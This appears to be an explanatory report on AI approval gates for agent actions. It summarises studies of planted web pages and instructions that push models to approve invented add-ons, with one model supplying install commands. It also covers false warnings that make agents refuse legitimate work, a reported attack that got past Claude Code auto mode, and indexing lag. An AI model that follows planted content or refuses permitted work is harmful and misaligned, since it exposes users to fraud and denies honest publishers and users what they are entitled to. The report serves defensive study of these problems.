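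Asking several models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read a shared feed of true fragments and inferred a false connection between the fragments. They accepted the resulting rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The agents gave different explanations, which made their agreement look independent, but they had all relied on the same unverified link.

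### From recommendations to verdicts

Most of these experiments measured recommendations or false conclusions, not approvals. An approval could be easier for an attacker to get than a recommendation, unless the operator sets a strict standard. A planted product has to beat established rivals to be recommended, but it only has to look acceptable to be approved.

Fact-checking comes closer, because it ends in a verdict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, had models judge 638 claims, each on the basis of three documents, and replaced one, two or all three with planted ones. The models chose among six labels ranging from true to false, including one for uncertain. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy with STEEL, a fact-checking method that assesses the evidence in stages.

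| Documents replaced | With planted orders | With real articles whose key facts the researchers had altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| One of three | 52.5% | 32.9% |
| Two of three | 53.3% | 17.1% |
| All three | 42.8% | 6.3% |

A system can therefore resist planted orders and still fail badly on altered facts. But orders did more damage than altered facts when GPT-5.4 simply read the documents and answered, without STEEL's stages. Two documents with planted orders cut its accuracy to 7.5 per cent, while two with altered facts left it at 33.2 per cent. So resistance to orders depends on the checking method as well as the model.

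Accuracy was low even without an attack, partly because a verdict of "mostly false" counted as an error when the right label was "false". The figures therefore don't show how often a planted document reversed a verdict. *Fact2Fiction* (2025), an earlier study of attacks on fact-checking systems, measures reversals separately from other errors, such as a verdict of "not enough evidence". A gate's operator needs to make the same distinction, because a gate that fails open approves the add-on in both cases.

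Like Chen and colleagues, nearly all of these researchers supplied the planted pages themselves, so their percentages apply only once a page has reached the model. Bi and colleagues cite one case from outside the laboratory. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. False evidence can therefore get through on the live web, but one case can't show how often such attempts fail.

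## Is it easier to make a gate approve or refuse?

Whether it is easier to make a gate wrongly approve or wrongly refuse depends on its model, its instructions and what it does when in doubt. In one experiment, two models recommended nearly every invented add-on that planted pages praised, while another model rejected a real product that nobody had attacked. Telling a model to be careful can help an attacker who wants a refusal, because it makes false warnings more effective.

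### Opposite failures in one test

Chen and colleagues saw both errors when they asked models to recommend skills for OpenClaw. They wrote ten high-stakes scenarios, such as booking travel or running payroll. Each model answered once with ordinary search results and once with three planted pages, all recommending a skill that didn't exist.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results: no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
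| Ordinary results: rejected the real product | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planted results: accepted the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.4-mini even supplied the exact command for installing each invented skill. Claude refused all ten, but it had been almost as unhelpful when nobody had planted anything. A gate that refused every request would also reject every invented skill, so Claude's refusals don't show that it could tell good skills from bad ones.

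Claude's refusals seem to have depended on what the skill would do. For four of the scenarios, the researchers wrote a version in which the skill only read information, such as by summarising flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude no longer rejected OpenClaw in any of these versions, but it gave no useful answer in three. It also made no false rejections in three cases about Hermes Agent, a similar product, or in eight about ordinary developer tools.

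Some of its wariness about OpenClaw was reasonable, because other OpenClaw skills have delivered malware. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a false rejection if it dismissed the real product as fabricated or unsafe, so some of the eight cases may have been defensible warnings.

The researchers then ran the planted-page test on 18 cases, six each for OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Anthropic's skills. Claude accepted none of the invented skills. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 and GPT-5.5, a newer model, accepted 16, so their high acceptance rates weren't limited to OpenClaw.

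The type of attack made little difference either. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in all 26 OpenClaw cases, which covered five types of attack and included 12 cases with only one planted page. Yet this model had been among the most resistant in the researchers' main test of product recommendations.

These samples are too small to give reliable error rates for any of the models, though the contrast between Claude and the GPT models is far too large to be due to chance. A model that accepted 15 per cent of invented skills would have about a 5 per cent chance of accepting none in 18 cases. Eight false rejections in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 94 per cent.

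Chen and colleagues point out that false rejections can benefit an attacker in a market full of invented brands, presumably because a scammer can rename a rejected product, while an honest publisher depends on a single reputation.

### How caution can help an attacker

After seeing GPT-5.4-mini's results, an operator might tell a gate to refuse whenever it finds a sign of danger. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested a similar instruction on agents that handle documents and do other tasks in simulated software environments.

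Xiao used 51 legitimate tasks, each with a clean version and a version that put a false warning in something the agent would read. The warning came from an unverified source, and the official records showed no restriction. Xiao counted a false refusal when an agent completed the clean version but failed the one with the warning. The table shows how often this happened with ordinary instructions and with an added instruction to put caution first.

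| | Ordinary instructions | Caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash went from the best result to the worst. It completed 96 per cent of clean tasks under both sets of instructions, so an operator who tested only clean tasks would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4's result is harder to interpret because the cautious instruction also cut its success on clean tasks from 88 to 71 per cent.

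Gemini 3 Flash also recommended more invented products than any other model in Chen and colleagues' main test. So the same model can be easy to influence towards both approval and refusal, and an instruction to be cautious may make it harder to manipulate into approving but easier to manipulate into refusing.

Alarming words may have caused some of the refusals. In a smaller test, Xiao gave agents seven tasks that a legal restriction should have made them stop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped in all seven when a prominent warning announced the restriction, but in none when the document stated the facts plainly. If a gate behaved this way, an alarming but false accusation against the invoice reader could sway it more than an accurate, plainly worded report of a security hole. However, the prominent warning also contained explicit prohibitions, which may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek also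 showed no such difference in a second test with publishing tasks.

Xiao got better results by telling agents to check a warning against official records or the underlying content before stopping. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate rose from 13 per cent under the cautious instruction to 100 per cent, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33 to 73 per cent. But Xiao had labelled each source's trustworthiness in advance and given the agents reliable records, and a gate looking up a three-day-old add-on may have neither.

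Xiao ran most tasks only once per condition, and the warnings were in the agents' working material, not in search results. The false warning also told the agent to stop, so it was partly an order. These rates therefore don't show how often a false review on the web would block an add-on, but they are good evidence that an instruction meant to prevent harm can make an agent easier to obstruct.

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that attacks can cause refusals. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) tested planted documents that stopped a system from answering questions. It counted a question as blocked only if the system had answered it before the attack. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) triggered false alarms in AI safeguards to block legitimate requests.

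Newer models are also vulnerable. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used planted documents to make nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refuse harmless questions. The attack also worked on models they had not used to prepare it. They attribute this to different companies' models refusing requests for similar reasons, so switching to another company's model may not help much.

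When an agent is choosing among competitors, tricking it into rejecting honest ones can lead it to wrongly approve the attacker. In *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026), false safety complaints about honest businesses led models to pick the attacker's listing in 60.4 per cent of queries, compared with 0.7 per cent when nobody had planted anything.

### Reversing a fact-checker's verdict

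*Fact2Fiction* tested attacks meant to change verdicts from true to false and from false to true in two fact-checking agents, DEFAME and InFact. Both agents split a claim into smaller questions and look for evidence on each. The tests used real claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. For each agent, the researchers kept only the claims it had judged correctly before the attack, which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact.

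Each claim had an average of 823 pieces of genuine evidence. The researchers added 1 to 8 per cent as many planted items, or roughly 8 to 66 per claim.

| | 1% planted | 8% planted |
|---|---|---|
| DEFAME: verdict reversed | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| DEFAME: any wrong verdict | 55.8% | 74.7% |
| InFact: verdict reversed | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| InFact: any wrong verdict | 65.3% | 77.0% |

The reversal rates were 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points higher than those of an earlier attack with the same number of planted items. But *Fact2Fiction* reports the two directions together, so its results don't show whether it was easier to discredit a true claim or to gain support for a false one. An operator would need separate figures, since the first error resembles a false refusal and the second a false approval.

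With 1 per cent planted, another 13 per cent of DEFAME's verdicts and 19 per cent of InFact's were wrong but not fully reversed. They became something like "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". A gate that fails closed would turn away even an honest applicant on such a verdict.

Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When DEFAME ran on DeepSeek-V3 instead, the reversal rate with 1 per cent planted fell from 42.4 to 25.5 per cent. A better model evidently helps, but with 8 per cent planted the attack still reversed 46.6 per cent of DEFAME's verdicts on DeepSeek-V3.

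The attacker also benefited from the written justification that the agents publish for each verdict. With 1 per cent planted, information from the justifications raised the reversal rate by 1.5 to 12.4 points, depending on the agent and how the attacker used the information. With 8 per cent planted, the gain was 3.0 to 6.6 points.

To correct a mistake, an honest publisher needs to know why the gate refused its add-on, but a scammer can use that explanation to prepare for the next attempt. The gate's operator could give applicants only a general reason and save the full explanation for appeals, but honest mistakes would then take longer to fix.

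Secrecy may be harder to accept in prediction markets. Under Hall's proposal, a bettor could run the published judge privately, read its reasons, and learn which evidence would need to change.

### Doubt without belief

An attacker may not need the model to accept a false claim. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on factual questions that required several pieces of information. The models searched a closed collection of about 197 million web documents. Each search returned five results, so a forged document appeared only if it outranked enough of the real ones.

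The researchers distinguished two ways the attack could succeed. A model could accept the false document as evidence, or it could fail to resolve the conflict between false and genuine documents and refuse to answer, which they call paralysis. The table gives the results for 100 questions from the HotpotQA question set, after three rounds of improving the attack.

| | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Adopted the false document | Paralysed |
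|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 90% | 35% | 36% | 26% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 22% | 11% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 9% | 6% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 47% | 5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.1 | 92% | 79% | 3% | 14% |

Under the newer attack, DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely accepted the false document, but it almost stopped giving usable answers. An older attack in the same experiment got it to adopt false evidence in 55 per cent of cases and to give no usable answer in 8 per cent, and its accuracy was 37 per cent. Counting only adopted falsehoods would have made the older attack look about nine times as successful, even though the newer one did more damage.

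The models had received descriptions of the previous round's attacks as a defence, which may have helped GLM-5.1 a great deal. In the first round, before it had these descriptions, its accuracy under attack was 30 per cent and it was paralysed on 57 per cent of questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no comparable improvement.

The test counted a correct answer as accurate only if the false document hadn't influenced the model's reasoning, and the attacker knew the right answer to every question. The exact rates therefore wouldn't carry over to a gate, but the difference between adoption and paralysis still matters for one.

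A gate that can't reach a decision must still approve or refuse the action, so it falls back on its default. It is therefore often easier to cause whichever error the default produces.

The amount of honest evidence probably also matters. GPT-5.4-mini accepted invented skills that no genuine page contradicted, whereas the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment could find real documents that conflicted with the false one. This suggests that attackers will often find it easier to get something new approved and to raise doubts about something established. Researchers would need to test both approval and refusal on the same gate to confirm this.

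### What each error costs

The easier error to cause isn't necessarily the more expensive one. Suppose a gate receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are sound. Each false approval costs the operator 2,000 and each false refusal costs 10. If a is the share of harmful requests that the gate approves, and r is the share of sound requests that it refuses, the total cost is:

10 × a × 2,000 + 990 × r × 10

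The total loss is 20,000 if the gate approves every request and 9,900 if it refuses every request. It falls to 895 if the gate approves 2 per cent of harmful requests (a loss of 400) and refuses 5 per cent of sound ones (a loss of 495).

Although each false refusal costs only a two-hundredth as much as a false approval, false refusals make up more than half of that 895 because sound requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Suppose the operator makes the gate stricter, which halves the false approval rate to 1 per cent and doubles the false refusal rate to 10 per cent. The total rises to 200 + 990 = 1,190, so the stricter gate costs more even without an attack.

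The best policy also depends on the cost of a false approval. The table uses the original error rates and the original cost of 10 per false refusal.

| Cost of one false approval | Approve everything | Refuse everything | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **200** | 9,900 | 499 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 9,900 | **595** |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 9,900 | **895** |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | **9,900** | 20,495 |

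With these error rates, using the gate gives the lowest expected loss when the loss from a false approval is between about 51 and 47,000. Below that range, checking isn't worth the false refusals it causes, and above it, even a 2 per cent chance of approving a harmful request is too high.

The cost of a false refusal also matters. If it were 50 instead of 10, and a false approval still cost 2,000, refusing everything would cost 49,500, far more than approving everything. Using the gate would cost 2,875.

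To use this calculation, an operator needs error rates from the gate's own work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of software that detects prompt injection, found that false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict how often the software would block an agent's work. It recommends measuring false alarms on the material an agent receives from its tools and calculating how many tasks they would block.

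An attack can change those rates. With the original costs, the gate would cost as much as refusing everything if attackers raised its false approval rate from 2 to 47 per cent. If the gate approved every harmful request, as GPT-5.4-mini did with the invented skills, the total would be 20,495, more than the cost of having no gate. Attackers can also submit more requests. With 100 harmful requests instead of 10, false approvals would cost 4,000 even at a 2 per cent rate.

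Attacks that cause only false refusals have a lower maximum loss. Even if the gate refused every sound request, the total loss would be 10,300. An operator who considers only these losses will therefore worry more about false approvals.

But the operator bears only part of the loss from a false refusal. The figure of 10 might cover the time an agent spends finding a different invoice reader, but not the sale lost by the publisher of the rejected one. If 10 of the 1,000 requests concern that publisher's add-on and a competitor gets the gate to refuse them all, the publisher loses every customer who relies on the gate. The operator loses at most 100, and the gate's false refusal rate rises by about one percentage point.

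## What goes wrong when search results lag behind events?

A gate can make the wrong decision even if none of the pages it reads is deceptive, because a search shows the web as it was when the search engine last recorded it. The gate may approve something harmful because a warning isn't in the index yet, or refuse something sound because a withdrawn accusation is still there. AI search products have taken from under an hour to more than five days to start citing a new page, and the dates on web pages are often too unreliable to show that a result is out of date.

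### How a page gets into search results

A search engine usually finds a new page when its crawler follows a link from a page it has already crawled. The engine then adds the new page to its index. It may keep a cache, a stored copy of the page that a search tool can give to a model instead of fetching the page again. Indexing lag is the time between when a page is published, changed or removed and when the index reflects it.

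The engine also has to work out how old the page is. A page may have several dates or none, and an edit may leave the original date in place.

An empty search has three possible explanations: nothing happened, something happened but nobody has published anything about it, or someone has published a report but the search index doesn't include it yet. The gate's model gets the same results in each case.

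How much an empty search proves depends on how likely a warning would be to appear. Suppose that 2 per cent of add-ons like the invoice reader are harmful, and that sound ones never attract warnings. Let d be the probability that, if this add-on were harmful, the index would already contain a warning. After a search that finds no warning, the probability of harm is:

0.02 × (1 − d) / [0.02 × (1 − d) + 0.98]

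For an add-on that many companies have used for a year, d might be 0.9, which gives 0.2 per cent. For one released this morning, d might be 0.1, which gives 1.8 per cent. A gate meant to approve only below 1 per cent should therefore approve the first and refuse the second, although the search found no warning about either. It should treat a new version of an old add-on like the second, because nobody has had time to find the new version's faults.

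### A warning that takes six hours to arrive

Suppose the invoice reader has received honest praise for months, but its latest version leaks bank details. The publisher discovers the fault and posts a warning at 09:00, but the search index doesn't add it until 15:00. The gate receives one request an hour, at half past.

| Time of request | Pages on the web | Pages the search returns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
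| 08:30 | Praise | Praise | False approval |
| 09:30 to 14:30 | Praise and a warning | Praise | Six false approvals |
| 15:30 | Praise and a warning | Praise and a warning | Refusal |

A better model would probably make the same six mistakes after the warning, since it would get the same search results. The damage grows with the number of requests. At 40 requests an hour, the six hours would produce 240 false approvals, which would cost 480,000 in total at the earlier figure of 2,000 each.

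The full delay is longer than the indexing lag. It begins when the faulty version comes out, because someone has to notice the fault before anyone can publish a warning. It may also continue after 15:00, since the warning has to rank high enough among months of praise for the model to see it. If the operator saves money by reusing each verdict for a day, the 14:30 approval would stand until 14:30 the next afternoon.

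### How long is the lag in practice?

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published 27 articles on three subjects and asked ten AI search products about them every day. Eight of the ten cited the articles on an invented concept within a week. The first citations took from 24 hours to more than five days to appear. Doubao, a Chinese product, cited the concept on the first day, while ChatGPT was slower. Qwen never cited the concept but cited articles on both other subjects on the first day, so a product's speed can vary by subject.

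In a separate test, the researchers paid a marketing firm $14 to publish posts about an invented research topic. One product cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it shows that such speed is possible but not how common it is.

These figures depend on more than indexing, because a product must also select a page before citing it. Liu and colleagues also put the 27 articles on websites that AI products already cited often. In another experiment, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. An honest warning on a security researcher's own blog might therefore take longer to reach a gate than a false claim on a popular site.

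Other tests also found short delays. Google and ChatGPT repeated the BBC journalist Thomas Germain's false hot-dog claim within 24 hours, although Germain told Scientific American that the website hosting it gets little traffic. In the data-void experiment, Google indexed the more visible pages within 48 hours. But Guerra and colleagues saw no sign of AI companies' own crawlers on the experiment's established website until ten days after publication. How soon a page reaches a gate can therefore depend on whose index the gate's search tool uses.

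Several larger studies measured the age of the pages that AI products cite. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models* (2026) found a median age of 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT. For pages about prices, which go out of date quickly, the median was 3.3 months for Claude and 14.0 months for ChatGPT. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI products cited newer pages than Google returned. On questions about cars, the median age was between 148 and 217 days for the AI products and 493 days for Google. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface* (2026) found that Chinese products cited more recent pages when a question was time-sensitive.

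These medians show that a search product can index a new page within a day and still base most of its answers on much older ones. An old page doesn't necessarily lag behind events, though, since a five-month-old page may still be correct and may be the newest one on its subject.

None of these studies tested whether someone could deliberately use indexing lag to get a request past an approval gate, so there is no success rate to compare with those for planted orders or false evidence.

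### Breaking news

Just after an event, many people search for it before reliable pages exist. One example in Golebiewski and boyd's work on data voids is the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. Guerra and colleagues recount that false claims blaming left-wing groups were online before any official information, and that people who searched for the town's name found them.

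In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, planted pages about recent events had 3.57 times the average odds of appearing in an answer, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 8. The researchers suspect that search products favour recent pages and that a real event makes a false claim easier to find, but they couldn't confirm either explanation.

They also collected the answers 25 days after publication, and most of the events were low-profile, such as exhibitions and conferences. The result therefore doesn't show what happens in the first few hours. The one page tied to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, appeared in only one of nine answers, which suggests that extensive reporting can keep a planted page out of the answers.

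Gates that settle bets are especially exposed to this problem, because bettors want to be paid as soon as an event is over. These gates can at least answer that it is too early to tell.

### When an old claim outlives its correction

The same six-hour delay can hurt an honest add-on publisher. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that the invoice reader steals passwords, then withdraws the article at 09:00. If the index keeps the old version until 15:00, the gate will keep finding the accusation and may refuse the add-on six times.

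Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they deleted all 27 articles after 11 days and kept questioning the AI products for four more days. Citations fell but did not stop. Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept when the experiment ended, so the full delay could be longer than four days. For an invented product, Qwen provided the citations before the deletion, while Doubao and another Chinese product, Yuanbao, provided the citations after it. Some products may therefore start to rely on a page after its publisher has removed it.

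The researchers did not publish corrections, so their test doesn't show whether a correction would have displaced the old claim sooner. In the hot-dog story, which is a single anecdote, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that ranked Notopoulos first, but an AI product still named Germain as champion when asked. Germain attributes this to a BBC article and several blog posts that had by then repeated the original claim, although the BBC article said it was false. If that is right, a correction that repeats a false claim can make the claim easier to find.

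### An old bankruptcy with a new date

On 8 September 2008, investors sold shares in United Airlines' parent company because of a bankruptcy filing from 2002. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's account of how the old news resurfaced. Late on Saturday 6 September, Pacific time, Google's crawler found a new link in a list of popular stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. The link led to an undated article about the 2002 filing. The top of the page showed the current date in Florida, 7 September 2008, so Google News indexed the article as new. A reader clicked on it there three minutes after the crawler fetched it.

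The article then did no apparent harm for about 33 hours, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008). At 10:53 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, a researcher at a financial research firm sent the news to subscribers through Bloomberg's terminals. David Schaper of NPR reported that the researcher had been searching Google for new bankruptcies and that the article was the first result. Bloomberg News published the airline's denial at 11:06, and Nasdaq halted trading in the shares about a minute later.

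By then the price had fallen by as much as 76 per cent. *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) reports that the shares recovered much of the loss but still closed 11.2 per cent down. The paper compares the share price with an estimate based on the wider market, other airlines and the price of oil, and finds that the effect lasted until the seventh day after the false report. Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, so the correction came too late for anyone who had sold at the bottom.

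The companies disagreed about who was to blame. The research firm said the article was dated 8 September 2008, while a spokesman for the newspaper's owner said its content was clearly about 2002. Google said it didn't know why the link had appeared among the popular stories. None of these accounts shows that anyone promoted the article deliberately.

The article was genuine and came from an established publisher, and Google had indexed it almost immediately. A gate that checked only the publisher's reputation, or accepted only recent pages, could have made the same mistake as the researcher.

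### Can a gate rely on page dates?

Search engines' date filters let through a great deal of information from after the cutoff date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for nearly 400 forecasting questions, restricting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71 per cent of questions on Google and 81 per cent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained strong evidence from after that date. For 41 and 55 per cent respectively, a page revealed the answer outright.

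El Lahib and colleagues fetched about 100 pages per question, and about a third of all the pages contained some later information. A gate that reads ten pages would run into this less often. A missile database from 2017 had entries up to 2023, and a 2016 article appeared beside a link to news from 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) had already given examples of such failures, and El Lahib and colleagues showed how common they are.

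These results also cast some doubt on the date filter in Kota's test of betting referees, although Kota used a different search engine. An operator might tell a gate to ignore pages less than a week old to try to exclude freshly planted ones. This rule would still let through new text added to old pages, and it would also exclude recent warnings.

A false date can also affect how a model ranks what it finds. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which seven models ranked 100 passages by relevance, then ranked them again with invented publication dates added. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list, in one case by 95 places. Larger models were less affected. The test used an extreme range of dates, from 1926 to 2025, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. But a gate's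 operator has good reason to test for this preference, because a page's publisher controls the date on it.

### Live search or stored pages?

Companies differ on whether their search tools fetch live pages or use stored copies by default. OpenAI's search tool for developers fetches live pages unless the operator turns this off, and an older version of the tool ignores that setting. Codex, the company's coding agent, normally uses stored results, which OpenAI says reduces exposure to instructions planted on live pages. But Codex switches to live search by default when a user gives it full access to a computer, which is when a planted instruction could do the most harm. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, defaults to a stored snapshot for web search in its Bedrock service.

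When a gatekeeper searches stored copies of web pages, it can't see a newly planted page until a crawler has recorded it. This delay gives moderators or the search company a chance to remove the page first, but it also holds up honest warnings. If the operator's supplier refreshed every page once a day, a warning posted at a random time would wait 12 hours on average and up to 24. A scammer can wait to apply until the planted page is indexed, while customers who need the warning are at risk until it appears.

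The length of the delay may be unknown. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, which covers a version of ChatGPT's search that uses only stored content, gives no guaranteed refresh time for any particular page. It lists new and rarely visited pages among those most likely to be missing or out of date, and most pages about a three-day-old add-on are both new and rarely visited. Results may not show when OpenAI stored a page, so a gate may be unable to tell whether it is reading this morning's version or last month's. Stored pages can also contain malicious instructions.

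On Bedrock, if the stored copy is missing a page the model needs, the model may report this or answer from the best information it has. A gate that outputs only a verdict could hide which of these happened.

Live search shortens the lag but doesn't remove it. If the gate already has a page's address, it can fetch the current version, including any corrections. But it still depends on a search index to find new pages.

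OpenAI's link check can also keep an agent from seeing a newly published warning, because the warning's address may not be in the company's index yet. If the software sends the agent to a different website, the agent may never read the warning.

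## Should the gate read the open web at all?

A planted page can't directly mislead a gate that never reads web pages, and both Google and Anthropic have built such gates. These gates check whether an action fits what the user asked for, which a model can judge without the web. But a gate needs outside evidence to judge whether an add-on is fraudulent. An operator can limit where that evidence comes from, though this somewhat reduces coverage and adds delay. Asking a person instead helps less than it might seem.

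### Two gates that don't read web pages

In December 2025, Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described a gate for the browser's AI agent. A planning model reads web pages and proposes each step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the step serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. If it vetoes the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again, or returns control to the user after repeated failures. According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), the critic was part of Chrome's auto browse feature in August 2026.

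Anthropic introduced a similar gate, called auto mode, for its coding agent Claude Code in March 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes all tool results, including web pages and file contents, from the classifier's input. It also removes Claude's explanations, because Claude might argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it.

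The classifier's quick filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the filter blocked. Together they blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised. The filter alone would have missed 6.6 per cent, but it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions.

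The classifier did worse on the cases of overreach when Anthropic added Claude's explanations and the tool results to its input. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest of these cases, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Anthropic's servers now review actions in many sessions, replacing Claude Code's own requests. In its current documentation, Anthropic promises to remove tool results only from the requests Claude Code itself sends, and doesn't specify what the server-side review reads.

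OpenAI chose a different design for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model reads relevant tool outputs and can look up missing context, though it rarely does. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewing model denied 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, but that testers found ways to mislead it.

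Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time with no gate at all, so this isn't good evidence that auto mode is the better gate. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer was 19.03 per cent, so a gate that reads tool outputs can still prevent many attacks.

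### Why such a gate can't judge the invoice reader

Suppose the bookkeeping agent requests approval to install the invoice reader. A gate can determine from the user's request and the installation command that the user wants to read invoices and that the command fits this purpose. But the request and command could be identical whether the add-on is safe or steals bank details.

If a gate receives the same text in both cases, it must approve them equally often. If a and r are again the gate's false approval and false refusal rates, then:

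a = 1 − r

A stricter instruction can therefore reduce false approvals only by adding the same percentage of false refusals. To avoid this tradeoff, the gate needs information that differs between the two cases.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but the tool was harmless in one and deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone in the other. TS-Guard, a gate that judges only text, blocked 8.8 per cent of the harmful commands and the same share of the harmless ones.

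They also gave one model different information about the same tasks:

| What the gate's model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the command's effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction made the model better at preventing harm, but the model still blocked most of the harmless tasks. It could distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones only when it was given the observed effects.

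Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode with one of OpenAI's models as its classifier, and 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing the classifier with their own gate in the same software cut the rate to 6.9 per cent. The missing information in these tasks was in the tool's code, not on the web, but a gate judging an unfamiliar add-on also lacks information it needs. The programmer Simon Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious third-party package (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

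A gate can still apply a rule when it has no evidence. Anthropic says that auto mode, by default, blocks downloading and running outside code but allows software that the project already lists as a requirement. Such a rule would block an honest invoice-reading add-on as well as a fraudulent one. For many of its rules, the classifier makes an exception if the user's message specifically describes the action. The user then has to judge whether the add-on is honest, and may have read the same planted reviews as the agent.

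### How a planted page still influences the decision

Even if the gate can't read web pages, the agent that proposes the action may still read them. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini supplied installation commands. A gate that read only those commands and the user's request would probably have found that the commands matched the request.

Google's claim about the critic allows for this, since Parker writes only that the web cannot poison it "directly". Anthropic also acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent may get past the classifier. Willison (2026) writes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in 80 per cent of attempts.

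Both companies also screen what the agent reads. Anthropic's software adds a warning when a tool result resembles an attempt to take over the agent, and Chrome can stop an action that seems to result from one. A false review of the invoice reader contains no such attempt, so neither screen would probably catch it.

### Reading less of the web

An operator who needs facts about the world can restrict the gate to a fixed list of sources. This keeps out strangers' pages but doesn't prevent someone from tampering with a listed source. The main drawback is that the listed sources may not cover something new, such as a three-day-old add-on. Somebody must also review each new source before the gate can use it, which adds delay.

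Auto mode's list of trusted destinations has a similar drawback. At first, the classifier trusts only the project's folder and the online repositories already connected to it. According to Anthropic, it may block an agent from sending code to the company's other repositories until somebody lists them. The classifier also ignores any list stored inside the project, because a downloaded project could otherwise add its own exceptions. A gate with a fixed source list needs the same protection against applicants adding themselves to the list.

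Chrome's designers planned a separate list of sites for each task. As Parker describes it, a component that reads no web content decides which sites are relevant, and the agent can't use any others. The first version was simpler and didn't separate sites the agent could only read from those where it could also click and type. A list made for the task can cover more subjects than a permanent one, but a relevant site may be dishonest. For example, the invoice reader's own website is relevant to installing it even if the site's claims are false.

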